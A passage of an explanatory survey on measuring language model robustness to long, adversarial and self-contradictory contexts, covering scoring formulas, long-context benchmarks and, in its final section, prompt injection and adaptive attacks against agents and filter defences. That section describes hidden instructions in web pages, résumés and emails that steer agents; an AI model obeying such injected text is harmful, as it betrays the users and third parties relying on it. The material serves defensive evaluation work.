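# Measuring language model robustness to long, adversarial or self-contradictory contexts

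## What robustness to a context means and how it is scored

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should follow the text it has received. The received text is called the context, and it includes standing instructions, the user's question, attached documents, earlier turns of the conversation and the output of any tools. Robustness to context is the degree to which a model keeps giving right answers, or keeps following the right instructions, when the context is very long, when someone has written part of it to mislead the model, or when its parts contradict each other.

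Models read text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) count about 1.33 tokens per English word and about 753,000 tokens in *War and Peace*. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol has a window of 1.05 million tokens, enough to hold the whole novel, while Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.5 has a window of 200,000. A model may still make poor use of text that fits easily in its window, so Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, separates the length a system supports from the length at which it remains useful.

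Chat systems divide the context into labelled parts, or roles. The system message comes from the product's developer and sets standing rules. User messages come from the person typing, assistant messages are the model's own earlier replies, and tool messages contain search results, web pages, files and the output of programs. The labels matter because the model should treat a developer's rule as an instruction but a sentence on a web page usually just as information. The model receives all the parts as one sequence of tokens, and it learns to treat the roles differently only through training.

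A long or filled context takes up much of the model's context window or crowds it with instructions. For example, a user might upload 400 pages of leases and ask for the notice period in one of them. The answer is in a single sentence, called the signal, and nearly everything else is a distractor.

An adversarial context contains text that someone wrote to make the model misbehave. For instance, a user might ask for a summary of a web page where the owner has hidden an instruction for any AI reader to recommend his product.

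A context is self-contradictory when two of its parts cannot both be true or the model cannot obey both, even if nobody meant any harm. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent (a model that acts through tools) that relies on an outdated policy document and approves a refund that the current rules forbid.

### Baseline and stressed conditions

A model may score low in a difficult context only because it cannot do the task at all. To measure robustness, testers therefore run the same items in a plain context (the baseline condition) and in a long, adversarial or contradictory one (the stressed condition), then compare the scores.

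Xu and colleagues did this with ten models, which attempted tasks both in clean form and with one piece of information removed, added or falsified. On tasks from banking, consulting and law, Kimi-K3 scored 40.0 on the clean versions and 39.0 on the altered ones, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 88.0 to 47.0. Both clean and altered scores are needed to see this difference in robustness. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still scored higher on the altered tasks, so somebody choosing between the two for messy work might reasonably prefer it. Kimi-K3 was less steady on a second set of tasks, built around software tools, where it lost 28.1% of its clean score and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 23.6%. Each set has only 25 tasks, so the gap between those two losses is too small to rely on, but the drop from 88 to 47 is large enough to take seriously.

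The comparison works only if the two conditions differ in little besides the stress. Dhara and Sheth (2026) use the usual method for testing length in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*. For each of 200 questions per dataset, they kept a passage of up to 256 tokens containing the answer, then put unrelated passages in front of it until the context reached 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. They excluded any unrelated passage that happened to contain the answer. GPT-4.1's score fell from 57.5% to 30.5% on questions that require combining several facts, and from 63.5% to 57.0% on questions with the answer in one place. The questions were the same at every length, so their difficulty cannot explain the drop. The study is more useful for its method than for its numbers, because the model is old and 2,048 tokens is tiny by current standards.

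A robustness score can depend as much on the choice of baseline as on the stress. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) had models navigate maps that they could see only one step at a time, with helpful, misleading or no route advice in the context. Cohere's Command A reached the target in 179 of 192 attempts with helpful advice, 38 with no advice and 22 with misleading advice. Its success rate with misleading advice was 82 percentage points lower than with helpful advice but only about 8 points lower than with no advice, so most of the larger gap came from the benefit of helpful advice.

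*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines robustness as preserving correct behaviour under small or insignificant changes to the input. It requires the tester to first specify which changes are permitted, such as those that keep the text within a set distance of the original. Distance is a poor guide for long contexts, since adding 100,000 tokens of irrelevant leases changes the input enormously but leaves the notice period the same. Tests of context robustness mostly keep the right answer fixed rather than limit how much the text changes. For contradictory contexts, the tester must first decide what the right answer is.

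### The basic scores

Suppose a model answers 200 questions in a plain context, then answers them again with the same evidence inside a long context. It gets 180 right the first time and 162 the second.

| | Right in long context | Wrong in long context | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in plain context | 156 | 24 | 180 |
| Wrong in plain context | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 162 | 38 | 200 |

Write B for accuracy in the baseline condition, S for accuracy in the stressed condition and n for the number of items. Three scores follow:

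- Absolute paired drop = B − S = (lost − gained) / n = (24 − 6) / 200 = 9 percentage points.
- Relative paired drop = (B − S) / B = 18 / 180 = 10%.
- Share of items whose correctness changes = (lost + gained) / n = (24 + 6) / 200 = 15%.

The drop is the losses minus the gains, while the share of changes counts both, so the two can differ widely. A nine-point drop here could have come from 18 losses and no gains, with correctness changing on 9% of items, or from 38 losses and 20 gains, with changes on 29%. The drop is useful to a firm that processes thousands of documents and cares about the total number of errors. It is nearly useless to someone who checked one answer in a short conversation and wants to know whether it will still be right in a longer one. That requires the item-level changes, in particular the 24 losses among the 180 answers that were right to begin with, or about 13%.

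Something like this happens with real models. Satla and Nagaraj relabelled the answer options on 50 questions, and GPT-4o answered 39 correctly both before and after. Yet 11 of its answers changed. Five went from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. Satla and Nagaraj chose this case after seeing the results because it was striking. They also repeated the unchanged prompt, which many tests don't do, and 4 answers changed even then. Some of what looks like sensitivity to the context is ordinary variation from run to run, so a tester has to measure that variation before attributing every change to the stress.

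Accuracy can also stay stable while individual answers change when engineers compress a model to make it cheaper to run. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found that compression could leave a model's accuracy within two points while 5% or more of its answers switched between right and wrong, which they called flips. Their measure leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another; including them on multiple-choice tests would raise the count by roughly 20 to 40%. Two "change rates" may therefore not be comparable unless they count the same kinds of change. A single rate also combines good changes with bad ones. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) points out that in tests where a user pushes back on a model's answer, one flip rate counts corrections and capitulations alike. Losses and gains need separate rates, each with its own denominator, because a model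 can lose only answers it had right. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) does this for the notes that agents store between tasks, computing the harm rate only over cases the model got right without the note and the help rate only over cases it got wrong without it.

Relative drops address a similar problem. A model that starts at 20% can lose at most 20 points, so it looks robust on the absolute scale only because it has little to lose. Xu and colleagues therefore divide the drop by the clean score. *100-LongBench* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same formula for length, with a model's average score at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens as the baseline. Models rank differently on this measure than on average score. Of four open models, Qwen2.5-14B had the best average on long inputs (40.7) but the worst relative loss (31.1%), while Llama3.1-8B averaged 36.3 and lost 17.4%.

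Dividing by the baseline score can also distort the comparison, however. Llama3.2-1B, the smallest of the four models, ranked second on relative loss even though its long-input average was only 20.4. Relative loss also ignores the score expected from guessing. On four-option questions, a model that falls from 30% to 25% has lost its entire advantage over chance, but its relative drop is only 17%. Absolute and relative drops can both mislead when reported without the baseline score.

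When a test includes several stressed versions of each item, the tester must also decide how to combine their scores. An average describes the typical loss, while *Brittlebench* (2026) reports the drop from the clean baseline to the worst-scoring alteration in a group. This worst-case drop can grow but not shrink as testers add alterations, so it means little unless they also report how many they tried.

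Not every context poses a question with a known answer. Where the stress concerns instructions, testers often report a compliance rate:

compliance rate = responses that follow the specified instruction / all responses

Whether a high rate of following an instruction is good depends on who gave it. Following the developer's rule is a success, and following the hidden line on the web page is a failure. The score also depends on whether it counts individual instructions or whole responses, especially when the context contains many instructions. A model that follows each of ten instructions 95% of the time, independently, follows all ten in only about 60% of its responses.

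For hostile contexts the standard figure is the attack success rate, which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define as the fraction of attacks judged to have produced the undesirable behaviour:

attack success rate = attacks judged successful / attacks tried

The judge may be a person, a program or another model, and its mistakes directly affect the rate. Because the formula has no baseline term, the rate also counts any behaviour that would have occurred without the attack. A tester can check for this by running the same tasks without the attack. That run also shows whether a model that resisted the attack still did the user's task.

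The last of the common scores turns a whole curve of accuracy against length into a single length:

effective length = the longest tested input at which accuracy is still at or above a threshold

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) graded every model against one fixed threshold, the score of the small model Llama2-7B at 4,000 tokens. All 17 models had claimed context windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half met the threshold at that length. The alternative is a relative threshold, say 85% of each model's own score on short inputs, and the choice can reverse a verdict. A model that falls from 95% to 78% passes a fixed threshold of 75% but fails the relative one, while a model that falls from 70% to 66% fails the fixed threshold but passes the relative one. A model's effective length therefore depends on which threshold is chosen. If testers try only a few lengths, they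 can only narrow the limit to a range, such as between 32,000 tokens, where a model passes, and 64,000, where it fails.

### Why a score needs an estimand

The nine-point drop in the invented example is exact for those 200 questions, but people run tests to learn about more than the questions in them. The true quantity that a score is supposed to estimate is called its estimand, and it needs its own definition.

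Chouldechova and colleagues explain the point with a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. These figures are indisputable as a record of the trial. But the claim that the new treatment is better concerns future patients, and it depends on two unknown survival rates that the trial only estimates. If the researchers had compared two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other, the comparison would have been invalid however many patients they enrolled.

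A performance drop measured at 32,000 tokens of random essays is a different quantity from one measured at 128,000 tokens of similar contracts, even if both papers call the result long-context robustness. To define the estimand, the quantity being estimated, a tester has to specify the questions, the kinds and lengths of context, the model settings and the standard of success. The population of questions alone makes a difference. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the second usually have wider error bars.

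A score can also fail to measure what it is meant to measure because of test settings such as the limit on reply length. Verma ran one model on school mathematics problems, and it scored 0.08% with replies limited to eight tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. Both scores are accurate records, but only the second is a sensible estimate of mathematical ability. In the navigation study, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached its target in 25 of 192 attempts when it could see only its surroundings and in 9 of 192 when its context held the complete map. However, 183 of the attempts with the map ended because a reply ran into the length limit, so the low score is almost no evidence of how well the model navigates with a map.

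Even a careful estimate can measure the wrong property. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of it in 445 language model benchmarks. About 78% defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of validity. Definitions of robustness are also easy to contest. Robustness can reasonably mean, for example, the average loss over the contexts people ordinarily send or the loss in the worst context an attacker could construct, and a model can do well on one and terribly on the other.

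Researchers disagree about what counts as good evidence of robustness. Some prefer controlled tests that change one feature of the context at a time, so that they know what caused a drop in performance. Others prefer realistic tasks because they doubt that drops on artificial material carry over to the documents and conversations people bring to a model. Security researchers tend to search for the worst case, and count a model as robust only if a determined effort to break it fails. Still others treat a model's self-reported confidence or stability as evidence of how it will behave.

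## Two views on long inputs: controlled tests and realistic tasks

In a controlled test of long inputs, a program builds the context. It writes or selects the relevant information, adds distractors until the text reaches a chosen length, and records the right answer. The designer can therefore set length and difficulty separately and score replies with a few lines of code. People who favour realistic tasks start from contracts, novels and software instead. They accept less control so that they can use text that somebody wrote for a purpose.

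Controlled tests can be built so that each item has exactly one right answer. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, Jain and Velingker (2026) plant a short alphabetical run of words in a list of random ones, then use a program to find and break up any other runs that arose by chance. Someone who writes a question about a 300-page contract can't be as sure that it has only one right answer.

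### From needles to graphs

The first popular test of this kind, the needle in a haystack, dates from 2023. The tester inserts one odd sentence, such as "The code for the blue locker is 4417," into a long unrelated text, such as a collection of essays, and then asks the model for the code. A reply passes if it contains the code. The tester repeats this with texts of many lengths and with the sentence at many positions. The test no longer separates leading models. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API* reported that GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions found the needle at every position in contexts of up to a million tokens.

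RULER extended the idea in 2024 to 13 tasks, including questions that need facts from more than one place. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) includes an example that asks for the address of the pub where Mick Carter, a character in a British soap opera, is landlord. Document 170 names the pub, document 252 gives its address, and more than a thousand other documents are distractors. The tester lengthens the test by adding documents, and the scorer checks only whether the reply contains the reference answer. RULER is now largely outdated too. Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) found in *LEAPS* that leading models had roughly saturated a set of retrieval tasks from RULER and a similar benchmark at 512,000 tokens.

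BABILong scatters the sentences of a very short story through the text of books. The story might say that Mary picked up the apple and later went to the kitchen, and the question is where the apple is. The easiest task requires one sentence of the story, the next two and the third three, so testers can vary the number of facts and the amount of book text independently. A version with no book text is the baseline. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) scores BABILong by exact match, so the first line of the reply, after some standardising, must equal the reference answer.

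OpenAI's MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) makes the needles hard to tell apart. A program assembles a long conversation in which a user repeatedly asks for short pieces of writing and the assistant supplies them. Two, four or eight of the requests are identical, such as requests for a poem about tapirs. Others are deliberately similar, such as requests for a story about tapirs or a poem about frogs, which OpenAI says can mislead the model. At the end, the user asks the model to reproduce, say, the sixth poem about tapirs with a random ten-character string in front of it. The model has to find the matching requests, keep track of their order and copy out the right reply.

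The scorer looks for the random string first and gives zero if it is missing. Otherwise it removes the string and compares the rest with the original:

match ratio = 2 × matching characters / total characters in both texts

A model that correctly copies 300 characters of a 400-character riddle and then stops scores 600/700, or 0.86. Even the wrong riddle gets a little credit for any matching text. *Trace as State* (2026) also reports the share of perfect copies, which shows how much of a score comes from partial matches. It scores replies blocked by a provider's content filter as zero, although a blocked reply doesn't show whether the model could find the riddle.

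Requiring an exact format can dominate a test's scores. Yen and colleagues ran the four-request version on Qwen3.5-35B, which scored 0.0 at every length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens but at least 93.8% on simpler retrieval. The model probably broke the format or ran out of room to reply, since it found nearly every needle but could not copy one passage out of 8,000 tokens.

OpenAI released GraphWalks alongside MRCR. It fills the context with a list of one-way links between points that have meaningless names. The model must find either all the points that link directly to a given point (its parents) or all the points a certain number of steps from a starting point. The second task calls for a breadth-first search, which means following every link from the start, then every link from the points reached, and so on. If the links are A→B, A→C, B→D, C→D and D→E, then D is two steps from A. But B→D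 may appear thousands of lines before A→B, when a reader can't yet know that B matters. OpenAI therefore argues that a reader could in theory solve MRCR, but not GraphWalks, in one pass through the text.

The scorer extracts the points from the final line of the reply and computes F1, a measure that penalises both missing and superfluous points:

F1 = 2 × correct points returned / (points returned + points in the right answer)

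If D is the right answer and the model returns B, C and D, it scores 2 / (3 + 1) = 0.5. But the right answer depends on how the question is worded. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) notes that an archived GraphWalks prompt covers points "at most" a given number of steps away, while the current code covers only points at exactly that distance. Under the older wording, B and C belong in the answer.

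Scoring is also difficult because an empty list is the correct answer when no point lies at the requested distance. In that case, the scorer in *Trace as State* gives full marks for a valid empty list and zero for a missing answer. The scorer used by Yen and colleagues may not make this distinction. Four Qwen3 models all scored exactly 29.0 on GraphWalks at 128,000 tokens, where they scored 0.0 on simple retrieval and on MRCR. One of them had scored 0.2 at 64,000 tokens. Most likely, the models had stopped producing usable replies and the scorer treated their output as empty lists, which were correct for a good share of the items.

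### Where the scores stand

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of that model in September 2026, gives these scores on MRCR v2 with eight identical requests:

| Context length in tokens | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 100.0% | 91.5% |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% | 73.8% |

GPT-6 Astra saturates the test up to 512,000 tokens and comes close at a million. The scores are each model's best at any level of reasoning effort, so someone using a lower-effort setting may get worse results. Under the usual scoring rule, each score is an average match ratio, so 96.3% could come from a few complete misses or from many small copying errors, a difference that matters to a lawyer who needs an exact quotation.

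In September 2025, the best MRCR score that Mai and Attia found was 0.256, on contexts of up to 128,000 words. They gave GPT-4.1 a score of 0.214. The news site The Decoder had earlier reported that the same model was 80% accurate, falling to around 50% with the full context window. The number of identical requests probably explains much of the gap. OpenAI's launch post charted the version with two, while Mai and Attia's printed example asks for the sixth riddle, so it has at least six. An MRCR score is hard to interpret without knowing the number of requests and the length of the context.

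Models have more room to improve on GraphWalks. According to jc-aiwiki, a third-party summary of the system card that Anthropic (2026) published in June, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 score 79.4 on breadth-first search at a million tokens, compared with 68.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. These scores cannot be compared with OpenAI's MRCR scores to rank the two companies. Even two GraphWalks scores may not be comparable. *TrajLong* (2026), for example, averages results from contexts below 128,000 tokens with results from 128,000 to 256,000.

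*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* uses longer MRCR tests, with eight-request conversations of 2 to 4 million tokens. A model trained on sequences of about 74,000 tokens scored zero on every conversation beyond 2 million. Tests can also reveal weaknesses without being longer. Yen and colleagues classify both MRCR and GraphWalks as tests of recall, because the answer is present somewhere in the context. This is debatable for GraphWalks, where the model has to work out which links to follow. Their own 12 datasets require more than recall. In six of them, a model must keep track of changes, and in the other six it must infer a pattern from many examples, such as how a particular chess player tends to move.

 

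In one dataset, a program sets up 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls, and then lists a long series of swaps. The model must work out where the balls on one table end up. Each step is trivial, but missing a single relevant swap can spoil the answer. At 512,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and other leading models often did no better than simple guessing strategies on this task, a similar one with piles of coins, and a simulated market. Yen and colleagues ran the models at medium reasoning effort and told them not to rely on code. An agent that can write a program would solve the cup problem easily, so the results apply only to what models can do by reading alone.

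### Making simple tasks hard again

Jain and Velingker designed their benchmark, PredicateLongBench, to restore difficulty without relying on length. In the basic task, the model receives about 26,000 random eight-letter words, or roughly 128,000 tokens, and must find five consecutive words in alphabetical order. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at high reasoning effort, with 100 items per row.

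| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the alphabetical run | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| Find the longest alphabetical run | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Find the run, with eight near misses scattered through the list | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Find the run, with the near misses clustered around it | 98 | 70 | 64 |

A near miss is a run of the same length as the sorted run, but with one pair of words swapped. Eight near misses among 26,000 words lowered Opus 4.6's score from 97% to 1%. When the near misses were next to the answer, the model scored 98%, so it could evidently tell a sorted run from a nearly sorted one. Jain and Velingker suggest that the cluster forms a distinctive region that the model can find.

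Another test used shorter words, fitting 60,000 of them into the same 128,000 tokens, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 92% to 10%. Token count therefore doesn't fully measure how much a model has to search.

Jain and Velingker also asked for every matching run when the list still contained only one, using an easier task in which words have to contain particular strings. The right answer stays the same, but the model has to rule out all other candidates. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 93% to 59% and MiniMax 2.7 from 50% to 30%, but GPT-5.4, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.5 lost three points at most. Opus 4.6 rose from 87% to 99%, only because it had refused to answer some of the baseline items. These figures don't really support Jain and Velingker's description of a big loss for most models.

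Most failures behind the near-zero scores occurred because the model reached its limit of 16,000 output tokens. With a limit of 128,000, GPT-5.4's score on the basic task rose from 62% to 92%, although scores on the harder versions stayed well below those on the basic one at every limit. The low scores show what these models could do within a fixed amount of reasoning, and newer models have since replaced them.

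The source of the words also mattered. When Jain and Velingker took the word list from real documents, scattered near misses lowered Opus 4.6 only from 61% to 49% and left GPT-5.4 at 36%. The same task with random letters had produced a much larger drop, and advocates of realistic tests worry about this kind of discrepancy.

### The case for natural documents

Yang and colleagues object to needle tests because the hidden sentence, such as the one about the locker, looks nothing like the essays around it, while people usually give a model material of a similar kind. In a folder of leases, for example, the relevant clause may look like fifty irrelevant ones. Unlike program-generated lists of links or riddles, real documents also use one term in two senses, leave things implied and spread their evidence unevenly.

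*LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,500 items built from documents on the public internet, including news, legal texts, medical papers, novels and code. The items cover 25 kinds of task in English and Chinese at six lengths from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, with five items for each combination of task, language and length. A model may have to list the articles on which two contracts disagree, put nine shuffled parts of a story back in order, or identify the paragraphs that support a sentence in a summary. Multiple-choice answers are scored by accuracy, lists by F1, and summaries by a mixture of word overlap and similarity of meaning.

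Five leading models drafted the questions, with a reference answer and an explanation of how to solve each one. Human annotators chose, corrected or rejected the drafts, and two more annotators checked each item. In an audit of 300 items, 97.3% had fully correct answers.

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first of 46 models with a score of 73.42, just ahead of GPT-5 at 72.61. These models are now old, but the pattern in their scores is still informative. Gemini scored 74.50 at 8,000 tokens and 71.77 at 256,000, so length made little difference to it. The type of question mattered more. The leading models scored 7 to 11 points lower on questions that required evidence from the whole document than on questions that a local passage could answer. Average scores were also low, below 49, on tasks that involve finding contradictions or tracking a long dialogue.

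Some of the scores partly reflect how the test was designed. Gemini scored only 50.77 on the items labelled "Extreme", but low scores there are largely a result of the definition, since Chen and colleagues gave that label to items that at most one of five strong models, including Gemini, could answer. They also cut text from the middle of any document that exceeded a model's context window, so some models lost points at 256,000 tokens on passages they never received.

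100-LongBench uses real articles while controlling the length of the context. To build an item, Yang and colleagues choose an article that contains the answer, add other articles suited to the same kind of task until the context reaches the target length, and shuffle them. They then try to separate long-context ability from prior knowledge and general skill at the task, which also raise a score. To filter out prior knowledge, they ask each question with no context and discard it if the model already answers well. To account for general skill, they score models on relative loss.

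That choice of score changes some conclusions. On RULER, Llama 3.1 70B averages 88.2 across lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, while Yi 34B averages 86.3. But Yi loses less of its short-context score, and at 128,000 tokens it scores 77.3 to Llama's 66.6. Someone choosing between them by average score would have picked the wrong model for very long documents. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a reasonably strong baseline.

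### How each side answers the other

The most practical objection to realistic tests is the human time they take. A document of 256,000 tokens holds about 190,000 English words, and somebody has to read it closely enough to write a fair question. Chen and colleagues compared ways of writing questions on 50 documents and found that the time people needed rose steeply with document length when they worked alone, but slowly when models wrote the drafts. Expert reviewers rated the jointly written questions 0.961 out of 1, compared with 0.948 for questions written by people alone and 0.896 for those written by models alone. However, the five models that drafted the questions also took the test, and all five finished in the top six. They may have done so simply because they were strong, but drafts from models outside the comparison would rule out the possibility that models score better on questions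 they helped write.

Controlled items take almost no effort to write, but long contexts are expensive to run whatever they contain. Yen and colleagues used only 50 items per dataset for the commercial models. With so few items, a model whose true accuracy is 50% will commonly score between 43% and 57%.

Leakage is a problem when a model has seen the test material in training. ∞Bench, an older benchmark that uses whole novels, replaces the names of the main characters as a precaution, but one of the examples that Mai and Attia print is still recognisably Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse*, with the Ramsay family renamed Bronwyn. A model that knows the book could summarise the plot without reading the supplied text. GPT-4.1 answered 97% of the multiple-choice questions about novels correctly, but it is impossible to tell how much of that came from reading without a run that leaves the novel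 out. 100-LongBench includes a no-context check for this purpose.

Fresh random items cannot leak in this way, but developers can still train a model on the same type of task. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* openly trains on 121 MRCR conversations with two identical requests and on 512 shorter GraphWalks items, then tests on harder versions to study whether the skill generalises. If a company did the same before publishing a score, the score would partly reflect practice on that type of task.

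The designers of controlled tests also object that difficulty in natural documents varies in ways nobody has measured. LongBench Pro uses different documents at each length, so the questions on longer documents may have been easier or harder, and Gemini's fall from 74.50 to 71.77 doesn't isolate the effect of length. Scores also depend on skills other than reading. *LongBench* (2023), an early benchmark of realistic tasks, acknowledges that its results depend partly on how well a model follows instructions. Open-ended work is even harder to score. On summaries of novels, the models that Mai and Attia tested all scored between 0.110 and 0.176 on a measure of word overlap, which leaves little room to tell a good summary from a poor one.

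Controlled tests have some of these problems too. MRCR's random string makes its score depend partly on how well the model follows instructions. Adding filler changes the text around the signal as well as the length of the input, so some experiments try to separate the two effects.

The sharpest disagreement is over relevance, because some controlled tests use tasks with no practical use, such as finding the sixth riddle about cars. OpenAI defends GraphWalks by comparing it to work in which a programmer jumps between files or a lawyer follows cross-references, but this resemblance is weak evidence that scores on the test and performance at such work are correlated. Yen and colleagues checked some links of this kind across 23 models. Scores on the cup-swapping task had little correlation with scores on any of their other datasets, including one about real software. Scores on a simulated task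 in which the model manages several machine-learning projects had medium to strong correlations with scores on several other tasks, including predicting chess moves and forecasting events. These correlations may reflect general ability, since strong models tend to do well at everything. Mai and Attia found a rank correlation of 0.90 between their long-context leaderboard and a leaderboard of general capabilities.

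Some tests avoid part of the dispute by using real material with a recorded answer. For one dataset, Yen and colleagues show a model the files of a public software project, followed by the changes programmers made to them in 2026, and ask what a few lines look like after those changes. The project's history contains the exact answer, so code can score the response, and the recent date makes it less likely that the model saw the answer in training. This method doesn't work for questions such as what an ambiguous clause in a lease means, because no record settles the answer. A test about the clause still depends on people who have read the lease and can agree on its meaning.

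## The view that robustness means surviving a search for the worst context

Controlled and realistic tests both fix the contexts in advance and average the results. Security researchers think this average is a poor guide to how a model will hold up against an attacker who chooses the text. Suppose a tester hides 50 different instructions, one at a time, in the material for each task, and exactly one of the 50 makes the model misbehave on each task. The average attack success rate is 2%, but an attacker who can try all 50 succeeds on every task.

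Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, made the general argument before today's chat models existed. Random testing can hardly distinguish a system that fails once in a billion inputs from one that never fails, because a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. Someone who is looking for the failure may find it much sooner. They therefore score each item by the worst result that an attacker could produce on it:

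worst-case loss = average over items of (largest loss over all permitted changes to the item)

If a successful attack counts as a loss of 1 and a failed one as 0, this is the share of items on which at least one permitted context works, or 100% in the example above. A tester can estimate an ordinary average from a few hundred samples. Nobody can try every permitted context, so testers have to approximate the worst case by searching. If the judge is right, every failure the search finds is real, but the search may miss others, so the measured rate is a lower bound on the true worst-case rate.

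### What the attacker may do

The formula is incomplete until someone specifies which changes are permitted. A threat model does this by stating the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute. For language models, a useful threat model also limits the number of attempts, because a system that withstands ten may not withstand a thousand.

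Much of the recent work concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the model was only meant to read, such as an email or a web page. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) call this indirect prompt injection in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is a user who types instructions to override the developer's.

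It isn't always obvious which goals count as an attack. In *MetaPI*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) decide by asking what the owner of a text is entitled to influence. A job applicant may write in her résumé that she is an expert in AI security, because describing her qualifications is up to her. If she uses the résumé to instruct the recruiter's agent to hire her, she exceeds her authority and commits prompt injection. Similarly, a supplier may change the amount on its own invoice, but an unrelated email that changes the amount is an attack.

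Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace. The attacker in *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) knows only the general families of defence, not which one is installed. It learns only whether each attempt succeeded, and it gets six rounds of revision. *PIPETTE* (2026) allows up to 250 attempts for each pairing of a user's task with an attacker's goal. A 10% success rate would therefore mean something different in each study.

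### How scores change when the test adapts

A static attacker writes the hostile text in advance without ever querying the system under test, while an adaptive attacker revises the text after seeing how the system responds. An automated adaptive test uses a program, often another language model, to propose a text, receive a score for it and try again.

Static tests no longer distinguish between the best models. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), leading models have saturated the static prompt injection benchmarks since autumn 2025. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Their attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority.

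*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) found a smaller gap between static and adaptive attacks. It tested seven defences in AgentDojo, a simulated environment where agents handle email, banking, travel and team chat, and compared the most successful static attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the success rates of these attacks averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B the gap was 11.5 points.

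These differences are not paired. He and colleagues ran the static attacks on 420 cases but, to save money, ran the adaptive attacks on only 40, which they describe as a "vulnerable subset". Some of the increase may therefore come from easier targets. Running the static attacks on the same 40 cases would show how much.

Ma and colleagues ran static and adaptive attacks against ten defences, including the filters PIGuard, DataFilter and ProtectAI. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, PIGuard blocked every static attack but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones. DataFilter let through 12.6% of static attacks and 33.4% of adaptive ones, and ProtectAI let through 7.2% and 15.4%. The size of the increase depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, PIGuard's rate rose only to 4.6%.

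They conclude that a low static score is easy to achieve, and they give two ways it can happen. First, the underlying model may already resist the fixed text. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the static attack in 0.3% of cases with no defence, so any defence added to it would appear to work. Second, the defence may block so much material that the agent can no longer do its job. PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by a quarter to a half on every model.

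Attack success also depends on how precisely the user's request specifies the action. Ma and colleagues separated requests that spell out the whole action, such as changing an address to one given in the message, from requests that leave the action to outside content, such as doing everything on an online to-do list. With PIGuard installed on GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases with the first kind of request and 54.2% with the second. An agent that has to take its instructions from a to-do list can't ignore all the instructions it finds there. A benchmark made up mostly of precise requests will therefore understate the risk to people who make less specific ones.

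### Injection inside long documents

Most prompt injection tests use short texts. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) puts the injected instructions into documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The model has to review a research paper, screen a résumé, review a code change or summarise an email thread. Each task has one set of synthetic documents and one set of real ones. In the paper-review task, an attack succeeds if the model rates the paper 8 or 9 out of 9.

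Liu and colleagues isolated the effect of length by keeping the paper, the attack and the model the same and varying how much of the paper they supplied. The table gives attack success rates.

| Text supplied | No defence | PromptLocate | MetaSecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 92% | 13% | 0% |
| Abstract and two sections | 93% | 19% | 2% |
| Full paper | 98% | 45% | 78% |

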